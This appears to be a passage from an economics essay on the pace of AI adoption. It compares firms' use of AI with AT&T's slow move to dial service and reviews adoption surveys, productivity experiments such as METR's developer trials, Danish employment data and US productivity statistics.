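AT&T was a regulated monopoly from 1913, which makes it an unusual example. Regulators limited its return on capital, which could have reduced its interest in cutting costs. But Feigenbaum and Gross think the rules encouraged automation, because AT&T could use expensive machines to justify higher prices. Newspapers often reported a price increase when dial service arrived.

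The effect competition would have had is harder to judge. A rival with cheaper or better service might have forced AT&T to move sooner. But competitors would also have divided each city's customers, leaving each company with fewer calls to cover the cost of its machines. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study that found cement plants facing more competition were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

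Other countries also took decades. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. American regulation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But both countries had state-owned telephone services, so the comparison is little evidence of how competition affects automation. The American independents faced competition before 1913 and few of them automated, but only early machines were available then. A bank or insurer that waited thirty years to use a good AI system could lose customers to a faster rival, a risk AT&T rarely faced.

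### Which uses of AI resemble the switchboard

Many important technologies required little reorganisation. Hybrid corn and antibiotics both spread quickly, and the farmers and doctors who adopted them could otherwise work much as before. Automation can also require little reorganisation, as when washing machines replaced laundering by hand.

Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. A "point solution" fits into existing work, while a "system solution" needs a new system around it. Software that flags suspicious card payments is a point solution, because the bank can handle flagged payments much as before. Barcode scanners were closer to a system solution. Shops could use them to speed up checkout, but to get the full benefit they needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on every package.

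AI that transcribes a doctor's notes is like hybrid corn in this respect. AI that decides which patients a hospital admits would be more like the switchboard, because staffing, beds, billing and legal responsibility all depend on that decision. Some tools may start as the first kind and become the second. A programmer who accepts an occasional suggestion from AI can work much as before, but a company whose AI writes most of its code has to change how it plans, tests and reviews software.

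Automatic switching forced so many other changes partly because the machine could do far less than AI can. It could not understand a spoken name, so customers needed dials and a new kind of number. It also could not help confused callers, so people still had to. A machine that could hold a conversation might have replaced the operator without any changes to telephones, numbers or directories. In the model, this would make β smaller, and automating the one task could be profitable on its own. AI that can work like a new employee should therefore spread faster than dial service did, even in tasks that interact with many others.

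AI could also do some of the reorganising. Much of AT&T's preparation was office work, such as designing a numbering plan, revising the accounts and writing instructions for customers. AI could have shortened that work considerably. It would have helped less with rewiring exchanges and delivering millions of telephones, and regulators would still have had to approve new prices.

Managers would still have had to decide to automate. AT&T's regional companies chose when to convert each exchange, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that similar cities in Massachusetts sometimes converted many years apart. Lawrence got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing city ten miles away, didn't get it until March 1939.

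## Surveys of how firms use AI

Researchers mostly study firms' use of AI by asking them whether they use it and what difference it makes, because nobody keeps a record of it like AT&T's archives, which show when each exchange switched to dial service. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The share was 78 percent in the United States, 71 percent in the United Kingdom, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia. The most common use was generating text with a large language model. In the UK, the only country with an earlier survey, the share using any AI had risen by ten percentage points in about nine months.

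Most of this use was light. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than a quarter did not use it at all, and only 7 percent used it for more than five hours. American employees averaged 1.8 hours, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled what they got done in that time, their total output would rise by only 4.5 percent. Hours are becoming a poorer measure of AI use, though, because an AI agent can work all afternoon after a person spends a minute giving it instructions.

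About nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or its productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years. They expected larger effects over the next three years.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| American executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| American employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

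The gains the American executives forecast would add about 0.75 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is a little over half of what the United States gained during the computer boom of the late 1990s, and far short of a sharp transition.

The survey's method limited how high the average forecast could be. Executives chose among five answers, and the researchers counted the highest, an increase of more than 5 percent, as 7.5 percent. An executive who expected productivity to double therefore raised the average no more than one who expected a gain of 8 percent. If the 12 percent of executives who gave the top answer really expected an average gain of 20 percent, the overall forecast would be about 3 percent instead of 1.4. A more telling result is that 60 percent of executives expected no effect on productivity.

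Executives know something about the near future of their own firms. In checks by Yotzov and colleagues, a firm that expected its sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another's went on to grow about five points faster. American firms have also become better at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent later did. In 2023, firms had expected AI use to grow much faster than it did.

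The effect of AI on a business is harder to predict, because it depends on systems that nobody has released yet. Between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised their forecast of job losses from 0.8 to 1.4 percent. Such a large change in nine months makes these forecasts a weak guide to the next three years.

### Why estimates range from 18 to 78 percent

The US Census Bureau has much lower figures. Every two weeks it asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and at the end of 2025 about 18 percent said yes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, examines why this is so far below the 78 percent that executives reported at almost the same time.

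The surveys' results differ partly because they weight firms differently. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, regardless of size. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. Yotzov and colleagues weighted their results by employment everywhere except Australia, so their American figure means that firms employing 78 percent of the workforce use AI.

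Allen thinks the main cause of the gap is most likely differences in sampling and in what each survey counts. But weighting by employment closes less than a quarter of the gap, leaving 46 of the 60 percentage points unexplained. For November 2025 to January 2026, a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), puts the bureau's result at 18 percent when every firm counts once and 32 percent when firms count in proportion to their employees.

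The wording of the question probably accounts for many of the differences between surveys. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. The share that said yes had reached about 10 percent by September. The bureau then began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 17 percent. In manufacturing it rose from about 5 to 12 percent. Very few of the additional firms can have adopted AI in the weeks between the two questions.

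Yotzov and colleagues asked an even broader question. They gave executives a list of technologies, including image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and asked which ones their business currently used. A list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, and a factory with a few robots could count as using AI even if it didn't use a chatbot. American firms that used large language models employed only 54 percent of the workforce.

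Survey results also depend on who answers. Around one in ten Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Senior executives are better informed, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may also run better-informed firms than average.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes two other widely quoted figures. One comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people, more than a third of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The other comes from Ramp, which handles business payments and can see which of its customers pay for AI. A St. Louis Fed blog post, *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), describes Ramp's figure, more than half, as a share of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample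 of American firms.

| Source | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | September 2025 | The firm uses AI to produce goods or services | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Winter 2025–26 | The firm uses AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | The firm uses AI in any business function | 32% |
| Survey of American workers | November 2025 | The worker uses generative AI on the job | 41% |
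| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | November 2025 | The firm uses any AI technology on a list | 78% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | The customer pays for an AI product that month | 56% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

All of these figures could be accurate, because the surveys asked different questions. People who expect a rapid transition tend to quote the high figures and sceptics the low ones, but neither the 18 nor the 78 percent measures how much work AI does.

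### How fast the share is rising

Following one survey question over time is a better way to judge the speed of adoption. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts Census data from a question whose wording stayed the same. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

This is a speed of about 0.5 in the formula that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. If every firm eventually uses AI, the share will pass 50 percent around the end of 2028 and take about eight years to climb from 12 to 88 percent. That would be slower than hybrid corn in Iowa and much faster than electric motors in factories. But the estimate uses less than a year of data, and the share may level off well below 100 percent.

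A change in wording has made the series' later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Dickey describes in *AI by any other name?* The Census Bureau has used the new term since 19 October, with a note that it was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms were then unsure whether they used it, up from 10 or 11 percent at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

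### The gap between large and small firms

In every survey that separates firms by size, large firms are more likely to use AI. The table combines British figures from *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) with American figures that the programmer Simon Willison calculated from Census data (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The British and American surveys asked different questions, so the table is better for comparing firms of different sizes than for comparing countries.

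| Employees | UK, about 2025 | US, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 24% | 21–23% |
| 10–49 | 27% | 22–24% |
| 50–99 | 36% | 28% |
| 100–249 | 38% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 44% | 41% |

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni's study for the European chambers of commerce, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country it covered. AI use also varies by industry. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40 percent of firms in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with 14 percent in retail.

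Some of the gap between large and small firms would exist even if their employees were equally likely to use AI. If each employee has a 5 percent chance of using AI for work, a firm with four employees has a 19 percent chance of having at least one user, while a firm with 250 is almost certain to have one. If one user were enough for a firm to count, almost every large firm should say yes, but only 41 percent do. Many respondents probably do not count a few employees using chatbots as use by the firm.

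The smallest firms also use AI more than their size would suggest. In the American data, those with one to four employees use it slightly more often than those with five to nineteen. Allen points out that young firms are active users of AI and tend to be small. In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues found that firms with older directors were less likely to use AI, even after allowing for the firm's size, age and industry.

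Good management may matter as much as money. Coyle and colleagues used a British government survey that scores firms on how they solve problems, monitor performance, set targets, and promote and train staff. Firms that scored 0.1 higher in 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1, were roughly 2.5 to 3 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023. The link held among firms of the same size, industry, age and region, and was stronger for AI than for cloud computing, robots or specialised software and equipment. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to use AI, as were those that let lower levels of the organisation develop products.

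This fits the history of earlier technologies, in which firms had to reorganise before they gained much. But well-managed firms may differ from others in ways the survey did not record. Fewer than one in ten surveyed firms used AI in 2023, and these early users may have needed unusual skill to benefit from the tools of that time. If later AI is easier to install, poor management might hold firms back less.

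### What executives say is in the way

Large firms have more staff and money for AI than small ones, yet many do not know what to do with AI. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), an Axios article from November, describes a private dinner at which human resources executives discussed the problem. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value the spending had created. Others said they might have to redesign entire workflows to benefit. Brian Elliott, an executive at the firm that hosted the dinner, said individuals were reporting gains in productivity but their companies were not seeing results. For example, AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what the code should do.

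Companies also worry about security and legal liability. A bank might have to pay if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it named resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth, even though it has an interest in presenting its products as easy to adopt.

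These are anecdotes, and several come from consultants who earn money by helping companies reorganise, but they resemble AT&T's problem with its switchboards. Boards are now pressing chief executives to get something for their spending, whereas AT&T faced much less pressure of this kind. A recruiter told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30 percent of their senior leaders because those leaders could not make the change.

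Peck also reports a claim by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that companies outside the technology sector are pulling back from AI. In the Census survey, however, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October. A firm could cut its AI spending and still report using AI, so both could be true. But in September 2025, an Apollo chart of the same survey had also seemed to show large firms starting to use AI less, and short dips in the survey's figures have been poor predictors of later AI use.

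### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

Individuals have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. In November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, and about half of the population used it for other purposes. Only about a quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and some of those used mainframe terminals. The internet had reached about 30 percent of adults by 1998, three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic.

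Much of this speed comes from how cheap and easy it is to start using AI. A PC was expensive, and somebody had to set it up and learn to operate it, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Fast adoption is therefore weak evidence that people rely on AI. Only 12 percent of American workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. Daily use had grown by about a third in a year, no faster than use overall.

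Firms seem to have connected to the internet faster than they are adopting AI. The economists Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found that by the end of 2000, nearly nine in ten American workplaces with at least 100 employees had basic internet access, such as email and browsing. In October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the Census Bureau's rates of AI use for firms of that size were 34 to 41 percent. But the internet had one more year to spread, and having email takes less effort than using AI in a business function, so the real difference may be small.

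The same study found that only about one in eight of those workplaces used the internet in more ambitious ways, such as changing how they dealt with customers and suppliers. AI shows a similar gap between some use and extensive use. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of the firms that use AI use it in no more than three of the fifteen business functions the Census Bureau asks about, most often in sales and marketing. Two-thirds of all firms that use AI use it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any.

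### Revenue as a measure of heavier use

A firm can count as an AI user in a survey because one employee uses a free chatbot, but someone has to pay for heavy use. AI companies' revenue therefore gives some indication of how heavily AI is used, which adoption rates don't measure.

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion a year later. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million to more than 800 million over roughly the same period. Revenue per user therefore rose only from about $20 to $25 a year, which suggests that most of the growth came from new users. Use varies widely around this average. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, which over a working year costs as much as about 600 subscriptions at $20 a month.

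A small group of heavy users could therefore account for much of the AI industry's income. Allen thinks demand in a few fields, such as software engineering, could justify the present investment in AI. Revenue could then grow rapidly even if almost all other fields used AI lightly. Such growth would support the view that AI can spread very fast where it works well, but it would be weak evidence about its use in hospitals or building firms.

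Revenue can also understate growth in AI use. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves while customers use twice as much, revenue stays flat. A payment shows that a customer expected some benefit, but not that the customer found it. The executive with the $10 million bill was still looking.

### Use that surveys miss

Some employees use AI without telling their employers. Early surveys found a fair amount of this, but Allen doubts that it still explains much of the difference between estimates, because executives now report high rates of use themselves. The Census working paper shows that it still happens. Weighted by employment, workers used AI for their tasks in 41 percent of firms, while only 32 percent of firms said they used it in a business function. Firms may also use AI without noticing, for instance when a supplier adds it to their accounting software.

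Surveys also don't separate trivial uses of AI from important ones. The share of health care and social assistance firms that use AI rose from 18 to 28 percent between November 2025 and October 2026, according to Kent Applied, and is now above the national average. But a clinic that uses AI only to transcribe notes counts the same as one that lets it choose treatments.

The executives who reported no effect may also have missed a small one. A firm's sales per employee change for many reasons, and few managers can tell how much of a change came from AI. If AI had raised productivity by half a percent, most would not have noticed. Their answers are therefore stronger evidence against large effects by the end of 2025 than against small ones. Payroll records and experiments can detect smaller effects.

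New firms are the most important omission for the argument about speed. Yotzov and colleagues note that AI could create jobs at firms that do not exist yet, which are outside their samples. The samples also leave out new competitors built around AI. An executive can correctly report that AI has changed nothing in the business, and such a competitor can still appear a year later.

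## Experiments, employment records and national statistics

An executive who says that AI has raised productivity is guessing what the firm would have produced without it. In an experiment, researchers can instead give AI to some workers, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups.

Customer support was an early subject. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced agents gained little. Some of the benefit seems to have come from learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026),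 a study of how people build skills, reports that agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.

Early coding trials found larger effects. In 2023, programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a set exercise 55.8 percent faster than programmers without it. But a set exercise leaves out much of a programmer's job, such as finding where to make a change in a large program that other people wrote. Field experiments at three large firms later found that a coding assistant increased the number of tasks developers completed, again mostly among the less experienced. In another experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were more likely to get the answer wrong than those who worked without it.

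### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen developers of major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, most of which would take an hour or two. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the developers thought it had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

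In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It published the results in February 2026. A negative number in the table means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
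| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep enthusiastic AI users in the trial.

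If developers keep a few tasks out of a trial, researchers can miss most of the time that AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens eight of them by 5 percent and the other two by 90 percent, so the total falls from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22 percent. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 percent.

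A reanalysis of METR's data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 percent speedup overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The trial therefore seems to have lost the kind of task that AI sped up most.

METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. In one, an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending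 on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it adds little to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Programmers have very probably become faster since early 2025, but no trial has reliably measured by how much. Such trials get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

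### Office work and customer service in 2026

In other kinds of work, researchers running trials still find people willing to work without AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose shopping site Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for help with past orders. The company randomly chose which support agents could use an AI assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and suggested a solution. Agents could edit or ignore its messages.

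Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as others to return with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents benefited most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back, a decline that a company counting only chats per hour would have missed. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' routines, since they handled several chats at once and spent longer away from each one when they used the assistant.

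Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, with or without AI. AI improved the work of people at every level of education, and helped those with less education most. But education still affected how well people did on a later task without AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model helped on average, but the gains depended on how well people could question it and check its answers. Those who were bad at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without the model.

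In all of these trials, the researchers chose the tasks, usually because AI seemed likely to help with them. Participants also often receive training, as aleximas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, whereas an ordinary employee may get a login and no instructions. The results are good evidence that AI can make people more productive, but we can learn little from them about how much of a working week it affects.

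### A 30 percent gain on a tenth of the week

Suppose that a task takes up four hours of a 40-hour week, and that AI lets people do 30 percent more of it per hour. If they still spend four hours on it, and the extra work is worth as much as the rest, their total output rises by 0.10 × 30 = 3 percent. But most jobs need a certain mix of tasks. A lawyer who drafts contracts faster does not need 30 percent more contracts. To do the same amount of every task, the lawyer now needs

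36 + 4/1.3 = 39.1 hours,

and can spend the remaining 55 minutes doing a little more of everything. Output then rises by 2.4 percent. The table also allows for checking AI's work and for people who do not use it, of whom there were still many in late 2025, when 41 percent of American workers used generative AI on the job.

| Assumption | Average time saved per week | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
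| Everyone does the task with AI | 55 minutes | 2.4% |
| A third of the saved time goes into checking | 37 minutes | 1.6% |
| Only 41% of workers use AI | 15 minutes | 0.6% |

If this happened over three years, it would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even an AI that did the task instantly and without errors would raise output by only 11 percent if it affected only the same four hours. If AI instead gave the same 30 percent gain on half of the week, output would rise by 13 percent before accounting for any checking. The effect on the economy therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads to more kinds of work.

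More of the gain can be lost before it reaches the firm's output. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that speeding up one task does not help a firm much if a later step is holding up production. This may already be happening in software. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, CircleCI, which tests code for other firms, found that its customers' automated test runs had increased by 59 percent. At the median team, however, runs on the main version of the software, from which teams usually release their products, fell by 7 percent. A few very active teams could account for much of the 59 percent, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, many teams seem to have been writing more code without releasing more of it.

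### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu used a similar multiplication to estimate AI's effect on productivity in the whole American economy. In a 2024 article, he estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6 percent of GDP and reduce their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

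The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, so most of the dispute is about the inputs. Aghion and Bunel used different inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent already looks low. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees used AI for an average of 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week by the winter of 2025–26. Hours of use are not the same as a share of GDP, but it would be surprising if AI use barely grew over the following eight years. His saving of 14 percent may also be low, because it came from early trials, including the one with customer-support agents, and today's AI can do much more.

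Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, raise a different objection to Acemoglu's calculation. An ordinary innovation stops adding to growth once everyone who needs it has it, but a technology that keeps improving, prompts further inventions and makes research more productive can add to growth for much longer. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out most of this because it counts savings on existing tasks. His figure is therefore a poor upper limit, but the objection does not provide a better estimate, since nobody has measured how much AI speeds up research across the economy.

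### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

Payroll records can show whether firms employ fewer people after they start to use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, combines an official survey of technology use with a register of every wage payment in Denmark. It identifies the firms that first used AI in 2023, extends each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, and measures how far actual employment later departed from that trend. It does the same for firms that were in the same industries but reported no AI use.

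Compared with those firms, adopters were about 6 percent below their own earlier path after two years and about 11 percent below it by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which were about 15 percent below their earlier path, while larger adopters stayed on theirs.

The small firms mostly hired less instead of dismissing people. A firm with 50 employees at the end of 2022 that grew by 3 percent a year would have had about 55 by the end of 2025. If it was 15 percent below that path, it would have had about 46, which it could reach by leaving a few vacancies unfilled. Across all adopters, employment fell about 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below trend in other occupations. The decline was sharper among young university graduates. Wages did not change.

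Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm that already planned to employ fewer office workers might adopt AI for that reason. The method also extrapolates from only two years of trends, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. If small adopters grew unusually fast in those years, extending their growth would produce a steadily widening shortfall like the one measured. The large difference between exposed and other occupations makes AI a more plausible cause, but about half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable for them, which would be surprising if it were already doing the work of 15 percent of their staff.

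If AI did cause much of the gap, the results complicate the idea that large firms will lead the transition. Large Danish firms were more likely to adopt AI, but small adopters changed the size of their workforce more. A small firm can rent AI without the large upfront cost that made AT&T start with big cities, and its owner can quickly decide not to replace someone who leaves.

Large adopters moved employment from exposed occupations to others while their total employment stayed on trend, which fits the step-by-step account. The survey recorded only whether a firm used AI, so these firms may also have used it in only a small part of the business. The study is therefore weak evidence that large firms are worse at using AI, but it gives a good reason to look for early effects in small firms.

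These effects are not yet large enough to show up in Danish employment as a whole, because the shrinking firms employ too few people. That could change, since the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. If firms with fewer than 100 staff employed half of all workers, 40 percent of those workers were at firms that used AI, and each such firm employed 15 percent fewer people than it otherwise would have, total employment would be 3 percent lower. Other firms would probably hire some of the people affected. Later adopters may also respond differently, and it will be late 2027 before the 2025 group has used AI for as long as the 2023 group had by late 2025.

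The American evidence is similar but less precise. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small, though AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling to find work.

### American productivity since the pandemic

If AI were transforming the American economy, output per hour should be growing much faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these rates for businesses outside farming:

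| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Growth has clearly recovered from the weak 2010s, but only to its long-run average, and it remains below the nearly 3 percent of the computer boom. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6 percent. That 1.3-point revision is several times the size of the effect in the worked example, so a single quarter cannot show whether AI is having an effect of that size.

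AI is probably not the main cause of the recovery. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that AI's effects on total productivity growth appeared small so far. They think the recovery mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but that AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

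In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity had risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but that a few industries accounted for most of the gains. Industries that used more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, yet AI use explained little of the overall change. The rise also began too early for AI to have had a large effect. In September 2025, nearly three years later, only about 10 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

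The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres but employs only 1.8 percent of workers, is the most likely exception. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Growth in the sector had already averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the acceleration is about six points. If the sector produces 5 percent of American output, this adds about 0.3 points to national growth. Some of the acceleration may come from the AI boom without anyone working faster, because data centres produce a lot of revenue with very few employees.

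Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November that building data centres for AI was pushing up demand and inflation, while productivity gains would come only "in the future" (Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus expected capital's share to rise before a singularity, but capital's share had already been rising for two decades before ChatGPT.

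Brynjolfsson argued in February that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible, citing a revision of the official jobs figures that cut the increase in employment during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, but the 403,000 jobs removed by the revision are only about a quarter of a percent of American employment. At about the same time, Torsten Slok of Apollo looked at employment, productivity and inflation and saw no sign of AI in any of them. He thought its effect might appear later, as in the productivity J-curve, or might not appear.

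The national figures are good evidence that a sharp transition had not begun by the autumn of 2026, because growth fast enough to double output in four years would show up even in figures that are later revised. The figures are much weaker evidence about 2030, because most firms still use AI only lightly and the figures mainly reflect older models.

### Frey and the cost of checking

Frey thinks the economy would be lucky if AI matched even the short computer boom. Computers mostly made it faster to calculate and find information. A spreadsheet does its sums correctly, and a source found online is the same as the one on the library shelf. AI produces the writing, code or analysis itself, and its mistakes can look plausible, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check the work. Frey calls the time this takes the "verification tax". In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had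 to answer for a court filing in which opposing lawyers had found invented citations.

Frey also cites a measure from the San Francisco Fed that removes the effect of working people and machines harder in good times. By this measure, American labour productivity grew by only 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025, while the headline figure for the last quarter of that period was 1.8 percent. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the first figure covers a whole year and the second is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Headline growth has been stronger since then.

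The argument about checking is stronger than the statistics. It fits AI's faster progress in programming and mathematics, where computers can do much of the checking. But Frey's evidence that checking can cancel out the benefit is METR's 2025 finding that AI slowed developers down, and METR now thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. How much checking is needed also depends on how often AI makes mistakes. A firm might read every contract if the system gets one in ten wrong, but only a sample if it gets one in ten thousand wrong. His forecast therefore holds only if AI remains unreliable at important work, or if firms and regulators insist on full checks long after it becomes reliable.

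If firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first draft, fewer people will eventually have the experience to check it. The weak hiring of young graduates in the Danish data would be an early sign of this shortage, if AI is the cause.

### A conference that changed within a year

Theoretical computer science shows how fast a field can change when its researchers face almost no barriers to using capable AI. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 papers for each of its two previous editions, while its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Researchers in this field need little more than a computer, and they don't need a compliance department's approval to use AI to write a proof.

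The organisers had to change almost as quickly. For the 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional automated review of their papers before submission. The programme committee rewrote the rules for 2027 because, as it explained in *STOC 2027*, AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under their names, and one author of each paper must explain it in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

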